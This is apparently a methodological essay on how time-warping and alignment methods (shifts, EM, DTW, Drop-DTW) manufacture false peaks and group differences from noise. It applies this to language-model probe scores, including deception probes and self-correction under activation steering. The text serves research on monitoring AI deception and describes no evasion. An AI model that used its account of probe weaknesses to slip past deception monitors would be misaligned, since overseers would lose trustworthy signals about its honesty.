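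Choosing data with a template is a source of bias separate from aligning data to it. Yin and Ling (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of the Structure from Noise Phenomenon in Generalized Procrustes Problems*, recall that Henderson explained how choosing particles with a template can produce meaningful-looking maps from noise, and that van Heel demonstrated this on random images. An analyst who drops the responses that fit the template badly, perhaps treating them as failed alignments, adds selection bias to the alignment bias.

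### Repeating the alignment

Analysts usually align more than once, using each average as the next template. They can also use expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard method for fitting models with unobserved quantities, to average over all shifts instead of choosing one. EM weights each shifted copy in proportion to exp(⟨y_i, T_ℓ x⟩/σ²). One might expect enough rounds of this softer alignment to remove the original template's influence.

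It does so very slowly. Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory (2026), in *Expectation-Maximization for Low-SNR Multi-Reference Alignment*, analyse EM on pure noise and prove that, with unlimited data, the phases never leave those of the starting template. Only the magnitudes shrink. With noise of standard deviation 1 and a small starting magnitude A, a wave's magnitude after T rounds is approximately

A / √(1 + 2TA²).

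A wave that starts at 0.1 still has 58 percent of its initial strength after 100 rounds and 22 percent after 1,000. If the analyst rescales each average for plotting, the plots won't show even this fading.

With a finite number n of observations, the phases drift, and their mean squared error after T rounds grows roughly as T²/n in the early rounds, so more data preserve the starting template for longer. In simulations with an Einstein portrait as the template, a single step of the soft method (EM) was more biased towards the template than a single step of ordinary best-shift alignment, and the portrait became visible after only a few noise images.

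When the data contain a real signal but both it and the starting template are small compared with the noise, EM needs a number of rounds at least proportional to 1/SNR to move substantially away from that template. SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the mean square of the signal divided by the variance of the noise. Running more rounds can also make the estimate worse. In one set of simulations, the true image was a portrait of Newton and the starting template was an image of Einstein. At moderately low SNR, the estimate first approached Newton and then got worse. The likelihood, the measure of fit that EM maximises, rose at every step, so it couldn't be used to decide when to stop.

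Balanov and colleagues report that using a smaller subset of the observations in each round makes EM less sensitive to its starting template. A simpler check is to repeat the alignment with a different starting template, such as one with two peaks or a peak in another position. If each run returns its own starting shape, that shape came from the template. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence that the shape is in the data, because smooth noise aligned to any single-peaked template gives a single hump.

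### What if there is a weak real signal?

Suppose every 100-token response contains a real event, one token long and at a random position, that adds 1 to the score, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. If we shift each response to put its highest score at token 50, the real event lands there in only about 8 percent of responses, because in the rest some other token happens to score higher. The average of the shifted responses peaks at about 2.55, almost the same as the 2.51 it would reach without the event. If the text contained a marker for the event, aligning to the marker would give a peak of 1, the correct height.

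Yin and Ling prove a related result for rotations. In their setting, each observation is a set of numbered points, such as landmarks on an object, and the analyst rotates it to match a template (Procrustes alignment) before averaging. When the observations are pure noise, the expected average has the same principal directions (singular vectors) as the template but may be stretched differently along each of them (different singular values). If the template extends equally along all its principal directions, the expected average is a scaled copy of it. In a simulation with a template of 4,000 points in the shape of Mickey Mouse's head, the head became visible after averaging about 10,000 observations of noise.

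They then add a real signal of strength η. If the template has at least as many independent directions as each observation has dimensions, the expected average changes only in proportion to η² when η is small, so a signal one tenth as strong makes about a hundredth of the difference. Effects proportional to η cancel because reversing the sign of an observation also reverses the fitted rotation, which leaves the aligned result unchanged, and the noise is equally likely to have either sign. Collecting more observations reduces the random scatter around this biased average, but Yin and Ling show that it doesn't remove the bias.

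### Flexible curves and smoothing

Shifts and rotations are simpler than the nonlinear warps that analysts apply to traces. The elastic mean is closer to that practice. To compute it, analysts find the shape with the smallest total squared distance to all the curves, after warping each curve to fit that shape as well as possible. They then give the shape the typical timing of the sample. *Shape-Preserving Treatment Effects for Functional Outcomes* (Chabassier, Olivier and colleagues, 2026) uses the elastic mean to study how patients' weight changes during treatment. The elastic mean recovers a template's shape if all the curves are warped copies of that template, apart from differences in scale and constant offsets, but it is biased if the curves also contain noise.

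Miolane, Holmes and Pennec (2016), in *Template shape estimation*, show where such a bias comes from using two landmarks in a plane, one of them fixed. Rotating the pair doesn't change its shape, so the shape is the distance between the landmarks. If the true distance is 1 and the measured position of the free landmark has a standard deviation of 0.5 in each direction, the measured distance averages about 1.14. Errors towards and away from the fixed landmark balance out, but sideways errors always lengthen the distance. More measurements bring the average closer to 1.14, not to 1. Miolane and colleagues derive this type of bias as a function of the noise level and propose correcting it with bootstrap procedures, which estimate the bias by resampling or simulation. Their theory assumes transformations that preserve distances, which ordinary time warping does not.

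Chabassier and colleagues measure the bias of the elastic mean by total variation, the full distance a curve travels up and down. Noise inflates the total variation because warping a noisy curve to a candidate shape also aligns some of the noise with that shape, and the aligned noise adds up instead of cancelling. The bias grows linearly with the noise level when the noise is large, and more slowly when it is small. It becomes a problem when the noise adds about as much total variation as the curve itself has.

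Very little noise in token-level scores can produce as much total variation as an event. A ten-token event that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 has a total variation of 2. In a flat stretch, independent noise with standard deviation s adds about 1.13s at each step, or 112s over 100 tokens. The noise therefore matches the event once s reaches 0.018, when the event would still be obvious in a single trace.

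Chabassier and colleagues recommend smoothing the curves before aligning them, which reduces the bias. Averaging each score with its neighbours over a ten-token window cuts the total variation of the noise from 112s to about 10s, where s is the noise's standard deviation, but leaves a ten-token event's total variation at 2. The noise then matches the event only when s reaches about 0.2. Smoothing doesn't help with a one-token event, because the same window lowers the event's height from 1 to 0.1 and its total variation from 2 to 0.2. Smoothing can also leave some timing differences uncorrected.

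Smoothing doesn't remove the false peak either. After the ten-token averaging, aligning the noise-only responses to a spike still gives a peak between 0.49 and 0.79, as the ten-token template did. In their weight study, Chabassier and colleagues could choose how much to smooth based on what they knew about the errors of home scales. Analysts of probe scores will often have no comparable knowledge, but they can at least compare the average with the individual traces. In the weight study, a competing method that registered the curves before the causal analysis produced an early peak and a late minimum that few individual patients showed.

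### From shifts to dynamic time warping

None of these theorems covers DTW directly. Both analyses by Balanov and colleagues concern cyclic shifts. Yin and Ling allow rotations and projections but assume that the analyst already knows which points correspond, which DTW has to find. The elastic mean allows nonlinear warps that preserve order, but it compares the signed square roots of the curves' slopes, whose overall size doesn't change under warping. DTW compares the scores themselves, and repeating a high score gives it more weight. The exact phases, the √(2 ln d) growth and the η² rule therefore may not hold for DTW.

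The mechanism carries over, as a small example shows. Each response has three tokens, each scored +1 or −1 with equal probability, so there are eight equally likely responses. DTW aligns them to the template (0, 1, 0) using squared differences. If the middle score is +1, DTW matches it to the template's peak. If the middle score is −1 but an outer one is +1, DTW stretches the outer token to cover the peak, because this gives a total squared difference of 3, compared with 6 without warping. Only the response (−1, −1, −1) leaves a −1 at the peak. The middle position therefore receives +1 in seven of the eight cases, and its average is 0.75. Each outer position averages −0.06 when the scores matched to it are averaged and the one tie is split evenly. The plain average of the eight responses is (0, 0, 0), and the aligned average is (−0.06, 0.75, −0.06).

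When a template has several features, a flexible warp can produce larger false peaks than a shift. If the template has two spikes, a shift can match both only where two high scores happen to be the right distance apart, and in 100-token noise the two false peaks reach only about 1.8 each. A warp that can search the two halves of the response separately puts the highest of 50 scores at each spike, which gives peaks of about 2.25. With ten irregularly spaced spikes, the peaks are about 0.8 for the shift and 1.5 for a warp that can search ten separate passages. A detailed template, such as a rise at the start of a refusal followed by a dip and a second rise, therefore gives some protection against false matches if the analyst only shifts the responses, but much of that protection is lost if a warp can fit each feature separately.

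## What happens to an event that some responses do not contain?

Only some refusals include a self-correction. If the template contains an event that a response lacks, the alignment should leave that event unmatched, but standard DTW can't do this because its path can't skip tokens. Every token gets a partner, including those at the peak of an event. Wu and Keogh (2020) write in *FastDTW is approximate and Generally Slower than the Algorithm it Approximates* that DTW "must explain all the data".

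### A partner for every token

Let A = (0, 0, 3, 0, 0) be a response with an event and B = (0.2, −0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0) a response with only noise. Their position-by-position squared distance is 0.04 + 0.01 + 8.41 + 0.81 + 0 = 9.27, almost all of it from the third position. DTW has to match the 3 to some value in B, and the closest is the highest noise value, 0.9. The path (1,1), (2,2), (2,3), (3,4), (4,5), (5,5) gives a total squared distance of 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 4.41 + 0 + 0 = 4.47.

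Alignment more than halves the distance between the two traces and raises their correlation from −0.17 to 0.96. On A's time axis, B now has its highest value exactly where A has its event. Anyone who sees only the aligned traces might conclude that B contains a weaker version of the same event.

A single pair accounts for 4.41 of the total cost of 4.47, so an analyst who looks up the worst-matched pair on each path would notice that B has nothing close to a 3. This check fails if the analyst first standardises each trace by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, because A's peak then becomes 2.00 and B's noise value becomes 1.92.

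Fitting the scale during the alignment has the same effect. *Affine and Regional Dynamic Time Warping* (Chen, Abdelmaseeh and Stashuk, 2015) aligns a year of daily temperatures from two Canadian towns, Sherbrooke and Resolute. Ordinary DTW matched many days in one town to the peak in the other. The paper's variant, which fits a scaling factor and an offset together with the path, gave a more sensible alignment. Both towns have a summer, so rescaling one town's temperatures to match the other's is reasonable. B, however, has no event to rescale, so fitting a factor and an offset to it along the path above multiplies its noise by 3.2 and lowers the cost from 4.47 to 0.58.

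### How often, how large and when

Forced matching is more misleading in an average, which doesn't show the individual pairs. Suppose 30 percent of a set of 100-token responses contain a one-token event that raises the score by 4 standard deviations, and the other 70 percent contain only noise. The analyst shifts every response so that its highest score is at token 50.

In the responses with the event, the highest score averages 4.04, and in 91 percent of them it is the event itself. In the others, the highest score averages 2.51, the height of the false peak in the noise-only example. The average trace therefore peaks at

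0.3 × 4.04 + 0.7 × 2.51 = 1.21 + 1.76 = 2.97.

About 59 percent of that height comes from responses that have no event. Very different sets of responses would produce the same peak:

| What the responses contain | Average peak after shifting |
|---|---|
| 30% have an event of 4 standard deviations | 3.0 |
| All have an event of 2.6 standard deviations | 3.0 |
| 15% have an event of 5.6 standard deviations | 3.0 |
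| None has an event, but each is 400 tokens long | 3.0 |

An analyst can't tell from a peak of 3.0 how often the event occurs or how large it is when it does. A histogram of the highest score in each response gives more information. In the 30 percent mixture, the noise-only responses cluster tightly around 2.5 and the responses with the event spread more widely around 4, so the histogram has a long right tail that would not appear if every response contained the same 2.6-deviation event.

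The peak also can't show when the event occurs, because the analyst put the peak at token 50. The fitted shifts contain timing information, but responses without an event distort it. If all the real events came at token 30, the highest scores in the noise-only responses would still fall anywhere from token 1 to token 100, and the average position across all responses would be about 45. A histogram of the positions would show a spike at 30 on top of a flat background, and the height of that background would roughly indicate how many responses have no event.

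### One heartbeat, a dozen partners

DTW can also match one token or passage to far too many others. Wu and Keogh call such a warping "pathological" and give the example of a single heartbeat that DTW maps onto a dozen heartbeats. They say the real purpose of a warping window is to prevent matches like this one, although many people think of it as a way to save computing time. On a collection of recorded gestures, the classification error rate was 5.2 percent with no warping, 3.4 percent with warping inside a window of 4 percent of the length, and 10.8 percent with unlimited warping.

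A window prevents extreme stretching by limiting how many partners a token can have. With a Sakoe-Chiba band of width w, one token can match at most 2w + 1 tokens in the other trace, so a one-token spike can cover at most 11 tokens when w is 5. However, every token must still have a match. In the example of A and B, the false partner is only one position away from the event, so even the narrowest possible band would have allowed it.

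Narrow windows also don't suit events that can happen at any time. Wu and Keogh imagine a researcher asking actors to fall over within two seconds of a beep. One actor falls at once and another just before the time is up, so only a window as wide as the whole recording can align the two falls. Self-corrections may vary as much in their timing. Widening the window to reach the late ones also lets the alignment select from more noise in every response without a self-correction.

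No warping window helps if two responses contain different numbers of events. Wu and Keogh consider it meaningless to compare a recording of 98 heartbeats with one of 103, since DTW would have to match the five extra beats to something. Suppose a template has one event, (0, 1, 0), and a response has two with a shallow dip between them, (0, 1, 0.5, 1, 0). The path with the smallest total squared difference, 0.25, matches the template's single 1 to both events and the dip. On the template's axis, the response appears to have one event.

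### Freeing the ends

The mildest remedy is to relax the rule that the endpoints must match. According to *Dynamic Time Warping-based imputation of long gaps in human mobility trajectories* (2024), Tormene and colleagues (2009) introduced a version of DTW that can leave out the beginning or end of a series. This is useful if only some responses open with a polite phrase or close with an offer of further help.

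The result depends on which trace the algorithm can cut. If it can use just part of B but must use all of A, the alignment distance falls only from 4.47 to 4.43, because the path can skip B's opening 0.2 but must still match the event to something in B. If it can cut A instead, it can match all of B to the two zeros before the event, at a distance of 0.87. This describes B better, but it discards the event and everything after it in A. When analysts average many responses on a common axis, they usually want every response to cover the whole template, so the template's event must be matched to something in each response.

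### A price for leaving tokens unmatched

In *Drop-DTW*, Dvornik, Hadji and colleagues (2021) worked on instructional videos, where only a few frames show a recipe step and the rest may show someone talking. Their algorithm can leave out elements anywhere in a sequence. It adds a fixed penalty, the drop cost s, for each omitted element and looks for the alignment with the lowest total of match costs and drop costs.

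The simpler form of the algorithm drops elements only from the video. Let i count the steps of the recipe and j the frames, with c(i,j) again the cost of a match. The algorithm fills three tables:

M(i,j) = min{ M(i−1,j), T(i,j−1), T(i−1,j−1) } + c(i,j)

L(i,j) = T(i,j−1) + s

T(i,j) = the smaller of M(i,j) and L(i,j)

M is the lowest total cost if the algorithm matches frame j to step i, and L is the lowest total cost if it leaves frame j out. The algorithm records the smaller of the two in T.

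This form assumes that every step of the recipe occurs in the video. The assumption is reasonable for the data that Dvornik and colleagues used, but it leaves the problem of the missing event unsolved. With A as the recipe and B as the video, the algorithm could drop any of B's noise but would still have to match the 3. An analyst whose template contains an event that may be missing needs the general form of Drop-DTW, which can drop elements from both sequences. For A and B, dropping the 3 adds a penalty of s and leaves a mismatch of 0.87. Forcing the match gives a total mismatch of 4.47, so the algorithm drops the 3 whenever s is below 3.60.

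Dropping and aligning in one step made a large difference. On CrossTask, one of the video collections, Dvornik and colleagues measured the share of frames each method correctly assigned to a step or to the background, and how well the predicted time intervals overlapped the true ones.

| Method | Frames correct | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DTW | 11.2% | 10.1% |
| DTW with free ends | 19.5% | 11.6% |
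| Drop poorly matching frames, then run DTW | 60.1% | 13.8% |
| Drop-DTW | 70.2% | 30.5% |

Dropping frames before the alignment does reasonably well on the first measure because most of the gain comes from recognising background. But this method ignores the order of the frames, so it leaves gaps scattered through the video, and DTW can't recover the discarded frames.

### The skip cost decides how many events there are

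Dvornik and colleagues warn that a low drop cost leaves most of the signal unmatched and a high one keeps the outliers. When an event may be missing from some responses, the choice of drop cost therefore partly determines how many responses appear to contain it.

In the mixture example, the template is (0, 4, 0), the algorithm squares differences, and dropping a score from either sequence adds the same penalty s. Matching a score h to the template's peak adds a penalty of (4 − h)², while dropping both adds 2s. For the values of s below, the algorithm therefore finds an event whenever some score in the response lies within √(2s) of 4.

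| Drop cost s | Finds an event in noise-only responses | Finds an event in responses that have one | Finds an event overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5% | 54% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 72% | 31% |
| 1 | 39% | 90% | 54% |
| 2 | 90% | over 99% | 93% |

The true share is 30 percent. A drop cost of 0.5 gives the closest estimate, but only because its errors nearly cancel. At that setting, the algorithm misses 28 percent of the responses that contain an event, and 29 percent of the responses in which it finds one are pure noise. Squared differences also penalise scores that are too high, so at s = 0.25 the algorithm can drop an event that reaches 5.

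Dvornik and colleagues set the drop cost to a percentile of all the match costs between the two sequences. They describe choosing the percentile as a way to build in a prior belief about how many elements are outliers. This is sensible if the analyst has other grounds for that belief, but an analyst who is trying to find out how common an event is would be assuming part of the answer. Dvornik and colleagues also trained a small network to predict the drop cost, which avoids choosing a percentile but requires suitable training data.

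The choice made little difference on CrossTask. The method correctly located between 44.6 and 48.9 percent of steps as the percentile rose from 10 to 90, and 49.7 percent with the learned cost. But the algorithm was given the steps in each video and only had to locate them, so the result doesn't show that a count of events that may be absent would be equally stable.

An analyst can choose s with a matched null, by running the alignment on noise-only traces and lowering s until it finds an event in at most, say, 5 percent of them. In the mixture, this gives s = 0.25, at which the alignment misses nearly half of the real events. The error rate is still worth knowing, and the analyst can report the counts at several values of s to show how much they depend on it.

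### Mismatch as a result

Biologists have a similar problem when they compare how a gene's activity changes as cells develop in the body and in a dish, because one of the two may lack some stages. *Gene-level alignment of single-cell trajectories* (Sumanaweera, Suo and colleagues, 2024) presents Genes2Genes, a method that labels each part of an alignment with one of five states. Three are matches (one-to-one, one-to-many and many-to-one). The other two, insertion and deletion, are gaps, which mark points that have no counterpart in the other series. The resulting string of states shows directly which stretches match.

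To decide whether two points match, Genes2Genes compares describing the data at both points with one shared normal distribution to describing each point with its own. Separate distributions always fit at least as well but need more parameters. The method measures the total length of each description in units of information, and it gives a match a low penalty if the shared distribution produces the shorter description.

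Each move from state y to state x has a second cost, −ln Pr(x | y). By default, one one-to-one match follows another with probability 0.99, at a cost of 0.01. The other states share the remaining 1 percent, so leaving a run of one-to-one matches has a cost of at least 4.6. This keeps the method from inserting a gap at every small difference. It has the same role as the drop cost in Drop-DTW, and someone has to choose it here too. Sumanaweera and colleagues searched a grid for the values that gave the fewest errors on 3,500 simulated pairs, so the method's accuracy of 98 to 100 percent on those same pairs is partly a result of the tuning.

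A control experiment on two simulated series with no shared process provides better evidence. Genes2Genes returned 100 percent mismatch. A competing method, TrAGEDy, which runs DTW first and then removes poor matches, still reported matching stretches. DTW has already warped the two series towards each other before TrAGEDy removes any matches.

The method can also miss part of a gap. When Sumanaweera and colleagues deleted more than the first 20 percent of one series, Genes2Genes reported a shorter gap than the one they had made. Gene activity was nearly flat in that region, so the method stretched the neighbouring part over some of the missing part. The same could happen with a probe score that stays near zero for long passages. The method also reports a gap if both series have the event at very different heights, so a gap doesn't necessarily mean that the event is absent.

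Genes2Genes would need some adaptation for probe scores because it estimates a distribution at each time point from many cells, while a trace has one value per token. The analyst could estimate the spread from repeated responses to the same prompt, but those responses differ in timing and would need aligning first.

### Detecting the event before aligning

A simpler approach is to decide which responses have the event and align only those. In the mixture, the analyst could require a score above 3.28, a threshold that the highest of 100 noise scores exceeds 5 percent of the time. This rule selects 27 percent of the responses, and 13 percent of those are noise. The analyst can then report the number of events, their heights and their positions separately.

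The threshold excludes 22 percent of the responses with a real event, mostly those whose event is small. The average peak among the selected responses is therefore about 4.3, although the true height is 4. Detecting the event in the text instead, for example by having a second model mark where a self-correction begins, avoids this bias but misses events that leave no sign in the text.

### What an average of self-corrections can show

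Averaging only the responses that contain an event creates a different problem, because the average doesn't describe the other responses. Self-correction is an example of an event that only some responses contain. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) pushed the activations of Llama-3.3-70B towards a topic unrelated to the user's question. The model usually gave a poor answer, but in 7.4 percent of 4,877 responses it stopped and started again, with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right". In 3.8 percent of all responses, the new attempt was better than the first.

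The researchers tracked 26 features of the activations through 146 successful self-corrections. They aligned the responses at the first token of the correction phrase and averaged the features in bins of about six tokens. The features were active while the model was off topic, started to decline as the correction approached, and declined further afterwards. Since the researchers used the text to align the responses, forced matching can't have produced this pattern.

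During the off-topic part, the features were 4.4 times as active as in 50 comparison responses. But none of these responses went off topic, because the model answered correctly at the first attempt in all 50. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the features are more active in off-topic text that the model later corrects than in off-topic text that it never corrects. If they were equally active in both, they would indicate only that the response is off topic. This is a real possibility because the researchers found the features by searching for ones that differ between answers to the right question and answers to the wrong one.

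The average also cannot show how well the features predict a correction. Suppose a signal rises before every successful correction and also in 20 percent of the other responses. Because successful corrections make up 3.8 percent of responses, 16 percent of the rises would come before one. An average over the successful corrections would look the same whether the signal rose in 20 percent of the other responses or in none. An analyst could check for these other rises by taking off-topic responses without a correction, choosing a point in each that is equally far into the off-topic passage, and averaging around those points.

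The bins after the marker also need care because corrections differ in length. A bin 20 tokens after the marker may combine responses still in the correction with others that have returned to the topic. If a feature switched off abruptly at the end of each correction, and corrections lasted from 1 to 30 tokens, its average activation would decline gradually over 30 tokens.

McKenzie and colleagues have stronger evidence that the features matter. When they set all 26 to zero, the share of responses with a second attempt fell from 7.4 to 5.5 percent, while zeroing random features with similar activity did not reduce it. They also gave the model the beginning of an off-topic response without any steering, and it corrected itself in 7.0 to 13.5 percent of cases, so reading the off-topic text is enough to trigger a correction. The researchers don't claim that the rise in the average shows the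 model monitoring its own activations.

### When fewer and fewer responses remain

A response also drops out of an average once it ends. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a direction in Qwen3-8B's activations that reflects whether the model is on the right track. They had the model answer 455 questions from AIME, a mathematics competition, ten times each. They averaged the projection onto this direction over 500-token bands, separately for the 1,584 responses that contained a backtracking phrase such as "Wait" or "Actually" and the 2,966 that didn't. The responses with backtracking had lower averages.

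Each band includes only the responses long enough to reach it, and Jiang and colleagues publish the counts:

| Tokens | With backtracking | Without backtracking |
|---|---|---|
| 0–500 | 1,584 | 2,966 |
| 2,000–2,500 | 1,319 | 1,325 |
| 5,500–6,000 | 458 | 305 |

By the last band, 29 percent of the responses with backtracking remain, but only 10 percent of those without, so neither curve can show how a typical response changes over time. Suppose that, among the responses without backtracking, the value stayed at 0 throughout the 305 longest and at 1 throughout the rest. Their average would still fall from 0.90 in the first band to 0.77 in the fifth and 0 in the last, because the shorter responses end earlier.

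Comparing the two groups within a band is safer, and the first band is the safest because it includes every response. The comparison there supports the claim that responses with backtracking tend to have lower values from the start. But the groups differ in more than backtracking. A response belongs to the backtracking group if one of the phrases appears anywhere in it, so longer responses are more likely to be included. If a phrase appeared by chance once every 5,000 tokens on average, 18 percent of 1,000-token responses and 70 percent of 6,000-token responses would contain it. Harder questions probably also lead to longer responses and lower confidence, which could produce the gap even if the projection were unrelated to the decision to backtrack. Since the model answered each question ten times, an analyst could check this by comparing only responses to the same question.

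Jiang and colleagues also averaged the projection around the backtracking phrase and found a sharp drop just before it. This result doesn't depend on comparing long responses with short ones, but it doesn't show how often a similar drop occurs without backtracking. Their steering experiment is more direct evidence of a link. Pushing the activations towards high value made backtracking less common, and pushing them towards low value made it more common.

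An analyst can see how the projection changes over a response by keeping the set of responses fixed. If the analyst averaged only the 458 and 305 responses that reach the last band, starting from their first token, every change in the two resulting curves would come from the responses themselves. The curves would describe only long responses, which make up 17 percent of the total.

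## What goes wrong when the same probe score sets the alignment and supplies the finding?

If an analyst shifts every response so that its highest deception score falls at token 50, and then reports that the deception score peaks at token 50, the finding only restates the alignment rule. The aligning signal is the measurement used to fit the warping functions, and the reported signal is the measurement whose aligned pattern becomes the finding. Here both are the same probe score. Warping makes even unrelated traces agree, so agreement afterwards is no evidence that the responses have anything in common.

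Neuroscientists call this circular analysis. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, define it as an analysis whose assumptions distort its results. They focus on "double dipping", where researchers use the same data to select something and then to analyse it. This is harmless if the result would be statistically independent of the selection when there is no real effect. Researchers meet that condition if they choose a brain region by its anatomy and then measure its activity, but not if they choose the most active region and then report that it is active. Kriegeskorte and colleagues count weighting and sorting data as kinds of selection. Warping is also a kind of selection, because it selects one matching out of many for each response.

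One of their demonstrations used brain scans of people looking at pictures of objects. The volunteers judged whether each object was animate in one task and whether it was pleasant in the other. The researchers first used all the data to select the voxels (small cubes of the brain image) that differed between any two conditions. They then trained a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. It identified both the kind of object and the task with over 90 percent accuracy, and did equally well when they replaced the scans with random numbers. When they kept the test data out of the voxel selection, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance, which was 50 percent. On the real scans, the classifier could still identify the kind of object with about 75 percent accuracy, but its accuracy for the task fell to chance, so the circular analysis had made a false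 finding look as strong as a real one.

The training and test data did not overlap, but they were split too late. An analyst who aligns all the responses before splitting them makes the same mistake.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues found double dipping in 57 (42 percent) of the 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008, and another 20 gave too little detail to tell. They did not conclude that all these papers were wrong, because the distortion may be small and a paper's main claim may not depend on it.

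### Which findings can the alignment produce?

One can check whether a claim is circular by asking whether the analysis would still support it if the aligning signal were pure noise.

| Finding after aligning responses by their deception score | Would noise produce it? |
|---|---|
| The deception score peaks at one common position | Yes |
| The deception scores of different responses rise and fall together | Yes |
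| The average deception score rises abruptly | Yes |
| The fitted shifts track a time that someone recorded separately | No |
| A second signal, with independent noise, rises at the same position | No |

A sharp rise in the aligned probe scores may be the least obvious of the circular findings. Even if the score rises gradually in every response, noise makes each trace steepest at some point, and a flexible alignment to a step-shaped template tends to line those points up.

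Williams and colleagues give two examples of the fourth finding. They aligned recordings from the smell system of mice using only the neurons' spikes, and the fitted shifts closely tracked when the animal began to sniff, which a pressure sensor had recorded separately. In a monkey reaching for a target, the fitted shifts explained 90 percent of the variance in when the hand began to move. Shifts fitted to noise would have been unrelated to the timing of the sniff or the reach. A comparable result for a language model would be that shifts fitted to a deception score predict where a reader who has not seen the score marks the first false statement.

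### A group difference made of noise

When two groups are compared, an artefact that affects both equally should cancel, but analysts may have a reason to treat the groups differently. Suppose an analyst believes that deceptive responses contain a hidden moment of decision at an unknown token and that honest responses do not. The analyst therefore shifts each of 200 deceptive responses so that its highest score is at token 50, and leaves 200 honest responses as they are. Each response has 100 tokens, but all the scores are independent noise.

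At token 50, the shifted responses average 2.51 with a standard deviation of 0.43, as the maximum of 100 draws does. The others average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The t value, which is the gap divided by its standard error, is

t = 2.51 / √(0.43²/200 + 1²/200) = 2.51 / 0.077 ≈ 33.

The analyst used the label of every response to decide whether to shift that response, so testing on held-out responses doesn't reveal the problem. A rule that calls a response deceptive when its score at token 50 exceeds 1.7 is right 97 percent of the time, even on responses that weren't used to set the threshold.

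Shuffling the labels reveals the error only if the analyst does it before the alignment. If the analyst shuffles afterward, each shuffled group contains about half of the shifted responses, so the groups hardly differ and the original gap looks enormous by comparison. If the analyst shuffles first and then shifts the 200 responses now labeled deceptive, every shuffle gives a gap of about 2.5, and the original gap no longer stands out.

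Few analysts would openly align only one group, but aligning each group to its own template has a similar effect. If the deceptive group's template peaks at token 30 and the honest group's at token 60, noise in each group will peak where its template does, and the plot will show the score rising 30 tokens earlier in deceptive responses. Templates estimated within each group can easily differ like this, because each starts from random peaks in that group's scores.

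The problem is harder to notice when the two groups are aligned with different settings. An analyst who thinks deceptive responses vary more in timing might let them shift by up to 20 tokens in either direction and honest ones by up to 10. If the scores are pure noise, the peaks then average 2.17 for deceptive responses and 1.89 for honest ones. With 200 responses per group, this gap of 0.28 is more than five standard errors.

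The comparison can also mislead when the event is real. In the earlier example of a weak real event, the average peaked at 1 after alignment to a marker and at about 2.55 after alignment to the highest score. Suppose both groups contain that event, but only the honest responses contain a phrase that marks it. If the analyst aligns the honest responses by that phrase and the deceptive ones by their highest score, the event will look more than twice as high in the deceptive group. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a similar case, in which a brain region was equally active under conditions A and B and inactive under C and D. They located the region by searching for places with more activity under A than under D. When they then compared A with B in the same data, A was significantly higher in 20 of 100 simulations, where a correct test at the five percent level would give about 5.

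The analyst can avoid these errors by aligning all 400 responses together, to one template and with one set of limits, without using the labels. Shuffling the labels afterwards is a valid test, since no label influenced any warp. However, any difference between the groups that affects the aligned traces can make the result significant. Longer responses produce taller false peaks, so a difference in length alone could be enough.

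After a joint alignment, the analyst still has to choose which token to compare, and even a seemingly neutral rule can bias that choice. Suppose there are 20 deceptive and 380 honest responses, and their probe scores are all noise. The analyst averages each group, adds the two averages, and tests the difference between the groups at the token where the sum is highest. The average of 20 responses is much noisier than the average of 380, so the sum is usually highest where the deceptive group happened to score high. At that token, the deceptive average exceeds the honest one by about 0.52, or 2.3 standard errors. Kriegeskorte and colleagues warn of this bias when one condition has more data than another. The bias disappears if the analyst picks the token from the plain average of all 400 responses, which weights each response equally.

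### Greenland and France

Climate researchers have built whole chronologies by matching patterns between records. Greenland ice cores record abrupt temperature swings during the last ice age, called Dansgaard-Oeschger events, and sediments and cave deposits elsewhere show similar swings. Because the dates of these other records are often very uncertain, researchers commonly assumed that the swings happened everywhere at once. They used the swings as tie-points, assigning the same age to matching layers in two records. This procedure, called tuning, gives a poorly dated record the time scale of a better dated one. Blaauw, Wohlfarth and colleagues (2010) point out in *Were last glacial climate events simultaneous between Greenland and France?* that tuning also removes any possibility of testing objectively whether the events were simultaneous.

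Circular reasoning is harder to spot when one result builds on another. Pollen in marine cores from the Mediterranean changes much as it does at Les Échets, a former lake in south-eastern France. Earlier research had reported that the changes in the marine cores coincided with the events in Greenland, but the researchers who dated those cores had aligned them with a Greenland ice core. The marine cores are therefore not independent evidence that the changes at Les Échets coincided with the events in Greenland.

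Blaauw and colleagues therefore kept the two time scales separate. They dated the lake sediments with 46 radiocarbon measurements and 21 luminescence measurements, which estimate how long ago mineral grains were last exposed to light. The sediments show seven phases of higher biological productivity, which look much like six warm events in the Greenland core, which researchers had dated by counting annual layers. For windows of time between 50 and 2,000 years wide, Blaauw and colleagues calculated the probability that an event fell within the window in each record, then multiplied the two probabilities.

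For windows of decades to several centuries, the probability of a simultaneous event never exceeded 10 percent. It reached 95 percent only when the window was wider than 1,000 years for one of the lake's events and at least 1,250 years for the others. Windows that wide can contain more than one event, so they provide little evidence about whether any particular pair coincided.

The low probabilities don't show that the events happened at different times. In the best-dated part of the lake record, the dates have a standard error of about 400 years. An event dated this imprecisely has at most a 10 percent chance of falling in any given century, so even simultaneous events would get low probabilities in narrow windows. Blaauw and colleagues conclude that the dates are too uncertain to decide whether the events were simultaneous, or even related. The intervals between events, which are less sensitive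 to errors in the overall time scale, gave little support for a match. Only one interval in the lake record resembled its counterpart in Greenland, and the others differed by many centuries.

Researchers need to check whether their sources are independent. Converting radiocarbon ages into calendar years requires a calibration curve, and one of the two curves in this study had been built by tuning marine sediments to a cave record. Blaauw and colleagues ran the analysis once with that curve and once with a curve based on separately dated corals. Probe studies can have a similar hidden link if, for example, the supposedly independent annotations come from a model trained on the probe's scores.

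### Fitting on some neurons and testing on others

Analysts can avoid this circularity by fitting the warps to one measurement and examining another. Holding out responses is not enough, because each held-out response needs its own warp. If the analyst fits that warp to the deception score again, held-out noise will show the same false peak.

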